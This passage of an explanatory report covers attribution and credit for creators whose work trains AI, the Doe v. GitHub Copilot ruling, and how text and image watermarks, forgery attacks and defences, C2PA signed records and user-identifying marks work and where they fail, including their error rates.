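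His objection is less persuasive as a case against paying musicians at all. A developer that trains on a recording copies all of it, including its protected melody and lyrics. Musicians can reasonably ask for a fee for that copying, and influence scores would then only determine how to divide the money. Brando goes further, arguing that payment should reflect the statistical use of works as well as literal copying. He suggests pooled royalties based on inclusion in the dataset or payments weighted by estimated contribution. Pooled royalties are easier to defend for now because influence scores are still so unreliable.

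McBrearty's argument is strongest for a song written without AI. The songwriter hasn't copied anyone's recordings into a training set, so if a society charged her because an embedding placed her ballad near a famous guitarist's work, it would be charging her for using a style.

### A right to credit

Some creators care more about their names than about royalties. In *The New Art Forgers*, a draft article from July 2025, Katrina Geddes distinguishes two complaints. An artist may want to stop people from selling AI imitations under her name, or she may want credit because a model trained on her work. In 2023, the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name. Copyright didn't help, because most such images are not substantially similar to any particular work.

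Geddes, a law professor at Ohio State University, wants Congress to let copyright owners sue over false claims of authorship under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. The Supreme Court largely ended such claims in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) by limiting them to the producers of physical goods. She would still allow imitation of style, which she values as tribute and a source of new work.

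This proposal need not widen copyright infringement, because the wrong lies in the false name. A songwriter who releases her ballad under her own name makes no false claim, even if it sounds like somebody else. But the Court in *Dastar* had a serious worry about creating "a species of mutant copyright law" that would limit the public's right to copy works whose copyright had expired. If failing to credit an earlier author also counted as a false claim, a folk singer could be sued over an old song that she was free to sing. Geddes would give the right to sue to copyright owners, which should exclude most such cases, but Congress would need to draft the rule carefully.

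She rejects a legal duty for creators to credit every influence. She would instead require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, as part of a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. This puts the burden on companies, which could keep a list of what they used, rather than on creators such as songwriters, who can't list everything they have ever heard.

### The GitHub Copilot case

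Programmers sought something closer to a general right to credit through Section 1202 of the US copyright statute, which forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice. They had published code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, often under licences that let anyone reuse it if they kept the notice. They alleged that GitHub's AI coding tool, Copilot, sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the notice.

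The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, opposed the programmers in a brief filed with the appeals court alongside Public Knowledge, another advocacy group. EFF warned that if the programmers won, Section 1202 would become a freestanding right of attribution, and people could face claims over lawful uses, including fair use, merely for leaving out a name. EFF accepted that many of these defendants would eventually win. But the statute allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so the threat of a lawsuit could frighten people into settling. EFF pointed to the "copyright trolls" who already make money this way.

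In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), decided on 16 September, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the programmers' claim. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the case, but held that Copilot creates a new work that never had the notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy of the code. The court refused to consider the programmers' theory about the input to the models because they had forfeited it, so that question remains open. Their two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal.

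EFF's Joe Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. The losing plaintiffs were also programmers, and they had a real grievance, since they had given their work away in return for credit and Copilot may have broken that exchange. But Section 1202 would have been too broad a remedy. If omitting an author's name were enough for liability even when the new work was only similar to the old one, a claimant could use a similarity score to threaten someone without first showing that the person had taken any protected expression. Ordinary copyright law still applies to verbatim copying, and it requires the claimant to show what the defendant took.

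### Similarity as information for users

Similarity tools can be useful outside legal claims. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) wanted to let people who generate music find out about its possible influences. They used embeddings to search about 5 million clips from a music generator's training data for those most similar to its outputs. In a listening study, people's judgements largely agreed with the software's rankings. The researchers also tested how changes to the audio affected the results.

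For this purpose, agreement with listeners is a reasonable test. Someone who generates a guitar piece and sees five similar recordings can listen to them, look up the musicians, credit one, ask for a licence or change the piece. If one suggestion is irrelevant, she loses a minute. The service should still label the recordings "similar" and not "sources", because a user who believes the software has identified the source may credit the wrong musician.

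## How watermarks are detected and how often the test is wrong

Watermark scores are easier to judge than song-similarity scores, which have no clear threshold for evidence of copying. The provider designs the watermark, so it can calculate how often unmarked text would appear to carry it by chance. This calculated rate matches test results well for ordinary web pages, but for computer code the actual rate can be more than 30 times higher. The companies behind the biggest text watermarks have not published error rates for the detectors they run.

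### Counting favoured words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed one of the simplest text watermarks in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Before each draw, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary in two, then slightly raises the scores of one part, the favoured tokens. After "cold and", the favoured tokens might include "grey" but not "overcast". The split changes with the previous token, so readers don't notice a pattern.

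The detector needs the key but not the model. It repeats the split at every word of a text and counts how many of the words are favoured ones. Someone who writes without the key should land on favoured words only as often as chance predicts. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of words, G is the number of favoured words among them, and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary.

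Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary, and 130 of a text's 200 words are favoured. An unmarked text of that length would have 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. The z-score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. If the counts for unmarked texts follow a bell curve, only about 1 in 90,000 such texts would score that high. Shorter texts give weaker evidence. With the same 65% share in a 50-word text, the z-score is 2.1, and about 1 in 60 unmarked texts would score that high.

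### Trying many keys on one text

The figure of 1 in 90,000 applies to one key. Suppose a provider gives each of its 10,000 users a separate key, so that it can tell whose account produced a text. The detector tries all 10,000 keys and reports the best match. For a text that somebody wrote without AI, the chance that at least one key reaches a z-score of 4.2 is:

1 − (1 − 1/90,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

The provider would accuse an innocent user about one time in ten, and the evidence against that user would still look like a 1 in 90,000 coincidence. To bring the chance of any false accusation down to 1 in 90,000, the provider would need a z-score of about 6, or roughly 142 favoured words out of 200. It would then miss more of the texts its users did generate.

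Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, show that this weakness affects existing systems that use one signal both to detect AI text and to identify the user. False flags become more common as the number of keys grows, and short texts make the problem worse. Fu and Russell propose dividing the words between a general mark, which is the same for everybody, and the user's own mark. A calculation on the preceding words determines which mark the next word carries. The detector uses only the general mark to test whether the text is AI-generated, so it runs one test however many users there are.

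The drawback is that each mark covers fewer words. In the counting example, if half of the 200 words carried the general mark and 65% of those were favoured, the z-score would fall from 4.2 to 3.0. About 1 in 740 unmarked texts would score at least that high.

False positives could also accumulate without user keys if a text is checked by many providers' detectors. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and about 190 organisations have signed the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which explains how. Each provider has its own watermark and keys. If a school ran an essay written without AI through 50 providers' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the essay would have about a 40% chance of at least one flag, assuming that the detectors err independently. The Code commits providers to making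 their detectors work together by February 2027. A shared service that reports any hit will need a much stricter threshold for each detector than one provider would need alone.

### How SynthID works

Raising the scores of favoured words changes how often the model uses them. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, can avoid this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it would use a version of the same method.

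SynthID chooses each word through a small tournament. The model draws two or more candidates in the usual way. SynthID then uses the key and the preceding words, generally four, to assign each candidate a number, and the candidate with the higher number wins. The simplest case has two candidates, one round and numbers that are either 0 or 1, with ties settled at random.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast", and the key assigns 1 to "overcast" and 0 to "grey". "Overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. Over many contexts the key favours each word equally often, so the model still uses each one half the time. The detector recalculates the numbers for the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, while marked text made up entirely of even choices like this one should average 0.625.

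The watermark is weaker when the model has little choice. If the model gives the next word a 99% probability, the two candidates differ only about 2% of the time, and the expected average is 0.505. Reaching a z-score of 4.2 would typically take about 290 words if the choices were even, but about 180,000 if they were this close to certain. Real systems use several rounds, which strengthens the signal, but no number of rounds can mark a word when all the candidates are the same. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one good continuation. Code and factual passages contain many such points.

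OpenAI announced in October 2026, in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, that it would start watermarking text in the EU. The proofreading company Vappingo identifies the method as textGrain. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain builds on a scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which a key determines the model's random draws. With a single fixed key, such a scheme tends to give similar answers when people repeat a prompt. textGrain leaves some of the randomness outside the key's control, which reduces the repetition but makes the watermark harder to detect.

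### Images and sound

An image has far more room for a watermark than a text does. A 200-word passage contains 200 word choices, many with almost no plausible alternatives. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million brightness values, and software can shift each of them slightly without anyone noticing. It can do this after the picture is finished, so the strength of the mark doesn't depend on how sure the model was when it generated the picture.

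The pattern can also survive changes that would ruin a text mark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, partly because a screenshot strips out signed metadata but can leave the pixel signal intact. Translation, by contrast, replaces every word of a text. The Code therefore generally requires both a watermark and signed metadata on images and audio, but accepts a watermark alone on free-form text, which can't carry metadata. It also lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators and fact-checkers, because the results may be misleading.

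Many image detectors are neural networks trained to recognise the pattern, so their false positive rate can't be calculated from a count, as it can be with favoured words. The provider has to measure it on a large collection of unmarked images.

### When the calculated rate is wrong

Most text detectors assume that in unmarked text, each word's score is independent of the others and follows a known distribution, as He, Shang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*. This seems reasonable at first, since a human writer doesn't know the key. In the paper's experiments, eight tests for Aaronson's watermark flagged between 0.4% and 1.5% of human writing.

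Repetition breaks the assumption that each word's score is independent. Suppose a song's lyrics are a 50-word chorus sung four times. The same phrase gets the same score each time, so if 33 words of the chorus are favoured by chance, the detector counts 132 out of 200. The formula puts the chance of this happening without a watermark below 1 in 90,000, but the true chance is about 1 in 60 because the lyrics provide only 50 words' worth of evidence. A detector can avoid this error by counting each repeated phrase once.

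Phrases also recur from one document to the next, and this is harder to fix. A key that happens to favour common sequences in computer code will give high scores to code by many different people. The calculated false positive rate is an average over all the keys a provider might have chosen, but the provider tests everyone with the one key it chose. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) measured this effect by testing 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks on unmarked text. The table shows the results for detectors that should have had a false positive rate of 1%.

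| Unmarked text | Favoured words: average rate | Favoured words: keys above 1.5% | SynthID: average rate | SynthID: keys above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.00% | 0.1% | 1.12% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 1.03% | 8.5% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 1.05% | 16.8% | 2.04% | 95.3% |
| Code | 1.13% | 23.8% | 34.12% | 100% |

The counting method's false positive rate averages close to 1% for every type of text, but for code it exceeds 1.5% with almost a quarter of the keys. A provider could avoid these keys by testing each one on plenty of unmarked text before using it.

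SynthID's 34% on code is a much larger error, and it occurs with every key. Unmarked code never went through a tournament, so the problem must lie in how the detector scores text. Another version of SynthID in the same test, SynthID-Base, flagged only 0.99% of the code, and textGrain flagged 1.00%. Part of the explanation may be that the detector Google's researchers originally proposed for SynthID is a trained classifier, which learns from sample texts what marked and unmarked scores look like. If those texts were mostly prose, the classifier could easily misjudge code. *TextSeal* (2026) argues that such a detector offers no guaranteed false positive rate, and replaces it with a z-score calculated much as in the counting example.

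*Watermarking* (2026) suggests relying less on theory by comparing a disputed text with real texts of known origin. If 4 of 999 unmarked essays score at least as high as the disputed one, the chance of an unmarked essay doing so is about (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The paper also recommends a comparison with marked texts, so that a provider can set one limit for wrongly attributing a text to its model and another for wrongly clearing one.

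Essays are no use as comparison texts for judging code, and the method needs many comparison texts to support a strong claim. With 999 essays, the strongest result it can give is 1 in 1,000, and a claim of 1 in 90,000 would require about 90,000 texts.

None of these corrections helps someone whose own writing has passed through a model. Anthropic explains that its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A singer who writes her lyrics in Welsh and has Claude translate them would get a positive result on the English version. The result would be correct that Claude was involved, but an "AI-generated" label would misdescribe the song. The calculated rate also excludes forgery, in which someone deliberately puts a provider's mark on another person's words.

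Watermark detectors are often confused with programs such as Pangram, which look for typical AI phrasing and don't use a key. OpenAI withdrew its own program of that kind in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. Researchers have found that such programs disproportionately flag people who write English as a second language. This finding doesn't directly apply to watermark detectors, because they don't look at style, but the strength of a watermark may vary between languages.

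### Missed marks

Google has open-sourced SynthID-Text, so outsiders can test the method even though they can't inspect the detectors companies run. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, applied it to answers from two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the same models' unmarked answers.

At 200 tokens, the detector found only 39% of the watermarked prose. At 400 tokens, it found 56% on one model and 59% on the other. It did little better than chance on code, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so they contained no signal to detect. Most of the others were short.

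A different detector might have done somewhat better, since Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average instead of Google's trained classifier. The miss rate also depends heavily on the model's settings, even when nobody has tried to remove the watermark. In one study, He and colleagues tested Aaronson's watermark at four temperatures (a setting that controls how varied a model's word choices are). At a temperature of 0.7, the best of the standard detectors missed 0.6% of 200-token texts. At 0.3, which makes the choices more predictable, the best one missed 18.5%.

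In the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, the watermark also appeared to do little harm to quality. It changed the prose no more than a different random draw would have. On programming problems, marked answers were correct as often as unmarked ones for one model and about three percentage points less often for the other.

### Watermarks as courtroom evidence

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) presents a framework for judging whether a court could rely on a watermark test. The framework draws on the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence, and on a federal guide to digital forensics. A method receives up to five points on each of 12 criteria, such as repeatability, documentation and known error rates, and needs at least 40 of the 60 points. It must also meet three separate requirements: independent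 examiners can calculate its error rates, repeated runs agree, and rewording a text raises its detection score less than 20% of the time.

Tamim and Khan tested three watermarks using MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit. The first was Kirchenbauer's. The second, Unigram, keeps the same favoured words throughout a text. The third was MarkLLM's implementation of SynthID, not the system Google runs. They generated 30 marked texts with each method and had a small language model paraphrase them. They kept the 846 paraphrases that were close in meaning to the originals but different enough in wording.

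| | Kirchenbauer | Unigram | SynthID (MarkLLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any change | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Valid paraphrases | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unmarked control texts flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |
| Points out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

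The high miss rates in the first row are largely due to the texts being only 50 tokens long. The first two detectors required a z-score of 4. If half the vocabulary is favoured, a 50-token text needs 40 favoured tokens (80%) to reach that score, while a 200-token text needs 129 (about 65%). SynthID's 24 misses were all verdicts of "uncertain", which is sensible for such short texts. The Code requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the texts the rule covers.

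The paraphrasing results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 100 paraphrases in the first column came from only nine detected texts, the 41 from five and the 59 from six. Still, they point the same way as a larger study by Liang and colleagues, which Tamim and Khan cite. In that study, SynthID's detection rate fell from 99.8% on unchanged text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every method's detection rate below 30%.

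The 5.4% is the most worrying figure for people who write their own work, but it isn't the false positive rate for unaided human writing. The ten flagged items were human-written passages that the small model had paraphrased, so the model had chosen many of the words. The flags were still false, because that model doesn't add a SynthID watermark.

The threshold probably explains much of the problem. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 on SynthID's scale, and this configuration counted anything above 0.53 as marked. A short unmarked text can easily score above that by chance. A version of a standard typing-test sentence scored 0.566. A provider that chose its threshold by measuring unmarked text could do much better, so the 5.4% is better evidence about this configuration than about Google's.

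Unigram detection missed 25 of 30 marked texts and failed on every paraphrase of the other five. The scoring system still rated it "conditionally" ready for court, because it passed all three gates and got exactly the 40 points required. Tamim and Khan acknowledge this as a limit of adding up points. A judge would probably learn more from the false positive rate and the miss rate for texts like the one in dispute.

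### What a clean result proves

A missed watermark doesn't directly harm anyone, since nobody loses income or fails a course because a detector found nothing. It can cause harm indirectly if people treat the negative result as proof of human authorship.

Suppose a teacher receives 200 essays, half of them generated by one chatbot, and the detector performs as it did on 200-token prose in the test by Nemecek and colleagues.

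| | Generated | Written by students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 61 | 99 | 160 |

Of the 160 essays without a flag, 61 came from the chatbot, so the lack of a flag lowers the chance that an essay came from the chatbot from 50% to 38%. That doesn't do much to help a student clear her name. It would help even less if students could have used other chatbots, whose watermarks this detector can't detect.

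OpenAI's checking tool, which covers images and audio, gives no firm result when it finds no signal. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's text might show no mark, including heavy editing, translation, a very short passage or a model released before the company added watermarks.

### What the providers publish

Someone accused on the basis of a detector's result would want to know how often that detector is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues found in September 2026 that no provider had disclosed how the threshold for its deployed text detector is set or how often the detector errs at scale. Anthropic's explanations give no error figures. In early December, its text detector was still in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and its help page described a positive result as "not fully conclusive". OpenAI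 gives no error rates for its image and audio checker.

Google published an evaluation of SynthID-Text covering about 20 million live Gemini responses. User feedback indicated that people did not like watermarked answers any less. This is useful evidence about quality, but it doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags text.

| Detector | False positive rate | Marks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, for Claude text | Not published | Not published |
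| OpenAI's, for images and audio | Not published | Not published |
| Google's, for Gemini text | Not published | Not published |
| Open-source SynthID, 200 tokens of prose (Nemecek and colleagues) | Set at 1% | 61% |
| Open-source SynthID, 400 tokens of prose (Nemecek and colleagues) | Set at 1% | 41–44% |
| MarkLLM's SynthID, 50 tokens (Tamim and Khan) | 5.4% | 80% |
| SynthID on unmarked code (*Are AI Watermarks Valid?*) | 34%, intended to be 1% | – |

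The companies' own detectors may be far more accurate than these figures indicate, particularly if they decline to judge short texts and code. The Code requires providers to measure their error rates on content of varied length and meaning, but it sets no maximum rate and lets them use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

Providers would lose little by publishing these rates. Nemecek and colleagues argue that even publishing a watermark's settings, such as its strength and the point at which the program switches it off for predictable text, would not expose the key or make the mark easier to remove. A single average would not be enough, because a detector that is right 99% of the time on web pages may be wrong a third of the time on code. Programmers would need the rate for code, measured with the key the provider uses.

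## Forged watermarks, signed records and marks that identify people

A detector's published error rates would not count forged watermarks, because the detector is correct that the mark is present. The mistake is concluding from a forged mark that the provider's AI made the content.

*Imperceptible but Forgeable* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who puts a company's mark on illegal images to damage its reputation. A forger could also mark a genuine photograph so that it looks fake, which might suit a politician who wants to dismiss an embarrassing picture. The photographer would then be accused of faking the picture, and a detector would appear to confirm it.

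### How often forgery succeeds

Amazon watermarks the pictures from its Titan image generator and offers a service that checks for the mark. Dong and colleagues forged the mark on 300 existing images, 100 from each of three collections, without access to Amazon's watermarking method. The service attributed all the images from two collections and 97 from the third to Titan, usually with high confidence. An earlier forgery technique had succeeded with only 28 to 42 images in every 100.

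After the team reported the problem, Amazon released an update on 28 March 2025. In its statement, Amazon promised more robust detection but did not say how many forged images still pass.

The researchers also forged three open-source watermarks, with an average success rate of 96%. The detectors' lenient threshold could have misidentified up to 5% of unmarked images as watermarked, but that explains little of this success. Compression, noise and blurring generally damaged the forged marks more than genuine ones. An investigator might use this difference to spot a forgery, although a genuine mark could be just as faint after several rounds of editing.

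Some watermarks can be forged from a single marked image. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* describes experiments from 2025 in which one such image was enough to make a real photograph look AI-generated. The experiments used semantic watermarks, which a generator builds into a picture as it creates it. Dong and colleagues wrote in the same year that no company had yet deployed these watermarks. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) also found that detectors confidently accepted forgeries after a single marked image leaked. It proposes a new watermark that resisted the same attack.

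Watermarks that software adds to a finished image can also be forged. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) forged several such watermarks, each from a single marked image and without knowing how the watermark worked. Google's image watermark is of this general type, but the paper doesn't establish how easy it is to forge.

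A watermark's design can greatly affect how easily it is forged. *CHORD* (2026) tested two image watermarks by giving a simulated forger 500 marked images and 300 unmarked ones to pass off as marked. The forger succeeded with 96.3% of the images under an older design and 2.0% under the paper's own. The second result is encouraging, but it comes from the designers' own test of one attack, and a different attack might do better.

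Forging a text watermark appears to be harder, because the forger has to change the words without changing the meaning. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested six text watermarks, not including SynthID. Against one of them, its program rewrote 62% of texts so that they kept their meaning and the detector judged them watermarked. The program learned from 100 examples, while an older method succeeded with 6% of texts after learning from 10,000. Another AI model wrote the 500-token texts to resemble human prose, so the result may not carry over exactly to a person's own writing.

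| Study | What the forger targeted | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Amazon's image detector, before the update | 97–100% |
| Dong and colleagues | Three open-source image watermarks | 96% on average |
| *CHORD* | Older image watermark | 96.3% |
| *CHORD* | The paper's own image watermark | 2.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | One of six text watermarks | 62% |

These are all laboratory results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, documented a case from October 2026 in which Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who had posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The case shows how a wrong flag can affect public figures, but not that anyone forged a mark. A wrong flag can come from an ordinary detector error or a forgery, and the person accused usually can't find out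 which.

### Randomised keys

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which the provider chooses one of several keys at random for each request. The detector tests a file against every key. It accepts the file as the provider's if exactly one key matches, and reports a forgery if two or more match, since the provider never uses two keys on one file. A forger who has collected many marked samples doesn't know which key produced which, so the forged mark tends to contain traces of several.

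With four keys, the success rate for forged images fell from 100% to 2% when the forger had at least 200 marked images. With only five images, the forger still succeeded 45% of the time, probably because such a small sample can come mostly from one key. The drop was smaller for text, where success fell from 56–80% with one key to 15–26% with four, and to 9–13% when the provider also mixed four types of watermark.

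Aremu and colleagues also prove a limit that holds however many samples the forger collects, provided the forger can't tell the keys apart and the tests for different keys are independent:

chance of success per attempt ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r − 1)

Here r is the number of keys. With four keys, the forger does best if the forged file has a one-in-four chance of matching each key. The chance that exactly one matches is then 4 × ¼ × (¾)³, or 42%. The paper's introduction gives a smaller limit of 1/r, which would be 25%, but the theorem doesn't support it. Adding more keys helps little, because the limit never falls below about 37%. The 2% is therefore only the result for one known attack, and the guarantee is much weaker.

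The proof also covers one attempt at a time, and the experiments assume that the forger cannot use the detector. That assumption no longer holds for some images. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google opened a public website in October where anyone can upload an image or video and check it for a SynthID watermark. Photographers can use the site to see what a detector will report about their work, but forgers can also use it to check their attempts and discard the ones that fail.

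The defence has other weaknesses. A forger who learned which key had marked each of many samples succeeded 65% of the time. Random keys provide no protection when a forger can copy the mark from a single image, as in the Bochum experiments. Testing several keys also means missing more genuine marks, as with separate keys for each user. Aremu and colleagues nevertheless consider the method ready for use. It can help an accused person, because finding two keys in a file is evidence that somebody tampered with it.

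### What a signed record proves

Signed records are harder to copy to another file than watermarks because each signature applies to only one file. If a small label signs a recording of a folk ballad under the C2PA standard, for example, the signature is not valid for any other recording.

1. The label's software writes a claim, which lists statements about the recording, such as when the singer made it and which program edited it. The claim includes a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the contents of the file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash.
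2. The software signs the claim with the label's private key, a secret number. If anyone edits the claim afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. The software attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to the label. A separate timestamp service can confirm when the label signed.
4. The radio producer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the label's public key, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

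If every check succeeds, the producer knows that whoever holds the label's key attached these statements to this exact file, and that nobody has changed the statements or the file since. The producer still has to rely on the label for the accuracy of the statements.

A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. If a streaming service converts the ballad to a smaller format, the hash no longer matches, even though listeners hear no difference. C2PA also allows a looser link between record and file, through a watermark or a code based on how the content looks or sounds. This link can survive conversion, but according to the standard, attackers may be able to construct different content that matches the same record.

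### A valid record that contradicts the watermark

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that an AI-generated picture can have a valid signed record describing only human editing. They call the combination of such a record and an AI watermark an Integrity Clash.

Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and marked each with Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They then signed the same images in two ways. One record named the image generator and disclosed that AI had created the picture. The other listed an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, which the C2PA standard does not require. All 500 misleading records passed the cryptographic checks, although the watermark detector still found the AI mark in every image. Compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot did not remove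 the mark.

The team also submitted an example to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that reads signed records. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it had the honest record, but as human-edited when it had the misleading one, warning only that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. A certificate from a trusted issuer would have removed that warning.

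The proposed solution is to check both the watermark and the record and flag any contradiction. This classified all 3,500 test images correctly, as expected, since the researchers had added every signal themselves and the watermark was strong. They tested only one watermark, on still images, and did not test the moderation systems that platforms run. If editing destroyed a weaker watermark but left the misleading record, the check would find no contradiction.

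The check also depends on the watermark being genuine. Suppose a photographer truthfully signs a picture, then somebody copies an AI watermark onto it and signs the altered copy as a human edit. Nemecek and colleagues' method would label the copy an "authenticated fake", although a camera took the picture. The table gives their label for each combination and another possible explanation.

| Signed record | AI watermark | Nemecek and colleagues' label | What else could be true |
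|---|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Silent zone | The file could be a human's work or AI-generated |
| None, or invalid | Found | Fragile provenance | Someone copied the mark onto a human's work |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated content | An AI generator that adds no mark made it |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified synthetic | The record may leave out a person's later work |
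| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | Authenticated fake | The content is human-made and the mark is forged |

A contradiction between the two signals is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which one is misleading. The photographer's best evidence would be her original file, with an earlier signed record and no watermark. Someone who never signed the original would need other proof.

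### Treating unsigned work as suspect

As more companies adopt signatures and watermarks, platforms and editors may start to treat work without them as suspicious. This would be a mistake while most honest work has neither. Suppose a news site receives 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are real photographs and 100 are AI-generated. If a tenth of the photographs have signed records and none of the AI pictures do, 910 pictures are unsigned, and 810 of those (89%) are real.

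The burden would fall mainly on people without the right equipment. Nemecek and colleagues list Photoshop and certain Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras among the products that can sign records, but a photographer with an old camera and free software may have no easy way to do so. If she made her own certificate, a checking site could warn viewers that it didn't recognise the issuer, as it did with the researchers' certificate. It would not show that warning for a misleading record from a company on its trusted list.

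The absence of an AI mark is poor evidence that a picture was not made by AI. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% supported labels like C2PA's. Novak notes that Google's public checker recognises only pictures from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A platform that trusted unmarked pictures would let through the output of many other generators. Distrusting unsigned pictures would not solve the problem, because most of the pictures flagged would be photographers' work.

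These harms are projections rather than documented cases. Signing also has benefits. A photographer who signs a picture when she takes it has strong evidence if somebody later claims it is fake, and a newspaper can show readers which version it published. These benefits don't require treating people who don't sign as suspects.

### Marks that identify the user

Dong and colleagues describe systems that assign each user a unique message at registration, store it in a database and place it in everything the user generates. If someone publishes a defamatory picture, the provider can use the message to find the account that made it. Such a message is more useful for tracing fraud than a mark that identifies only the model.

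The technique has an older, less controversial use in tracing leaks. A photographer might send each licensee a copy with its own hidden mark, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever received it. *Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) describes such a system, designed to withstand licensees who blend their copies to hide the source. In a test with a million registered users and ten people blending copies, the system identified all ten in 99% of trials.

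The method also named at least one innocent user in 1.1% of trials, close to the 1% the researchers had allowed for. To get a rate that low, they had to set the chance of a false match with any one user at one in 100 million. If companies investigated 1,000 leaks this way, about 11 results would include an innocent person. Nurlanov and colleagues report the 1.1% rate clearly, but a licensee who received only an accusation might never learn it.

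*CSGuard* (2026) describes a forgery attack in which someone takes an image that an innocent user generated and produces a harmful image with the same watermark. The provider's check then attributes the harmful image to the innocent user. A low false positive rate would make the accusation look stronger, even though that rate doesn't account for forgery.

Identifying marks also threaten people who have done nothing wrong but need to remain anonymous. Many colour laser printers, for example, print a faint pattern of yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers and found that it encoded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The dots don't contain a name, but an employer or shop may know who had the printer.

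In the best-known case, *The Intercept* published a classified report in 2017 that Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked. Outside analysts read the printer's serial number and the date from the tracking dots in the published scan. According to the FBI's affidavit, however, investigators found Winner by checking who had printed the report. Six people had, and Winner's desk computer showed email contact with the news outlet. The dots could have helped to expose her, but the affidavit doesn't show that they did, so the case is less clear-cut than people often suggest.

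The exposure of anonymous authors through AI watermarks is a projected harm. Suppose the ballad's writer asks a chatbot to polish an anonymous account of abuse at a record label. If the provider marks each user's text differently, the label could ask a court to make the provider identify her account. She might not know the text was traceable. Keeping the detector private would stop the label from checking the text on its own, but it wouldn't protect her from the provider or a court order.

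A provider doesn't need to take this risk to prevent forgery. In Aremu and colleagues' scheme, the keys change at random between requests and don't have to correspond to particular users. A provider that also wants to trace accounts should have to justify that separately.

### What marking laws require

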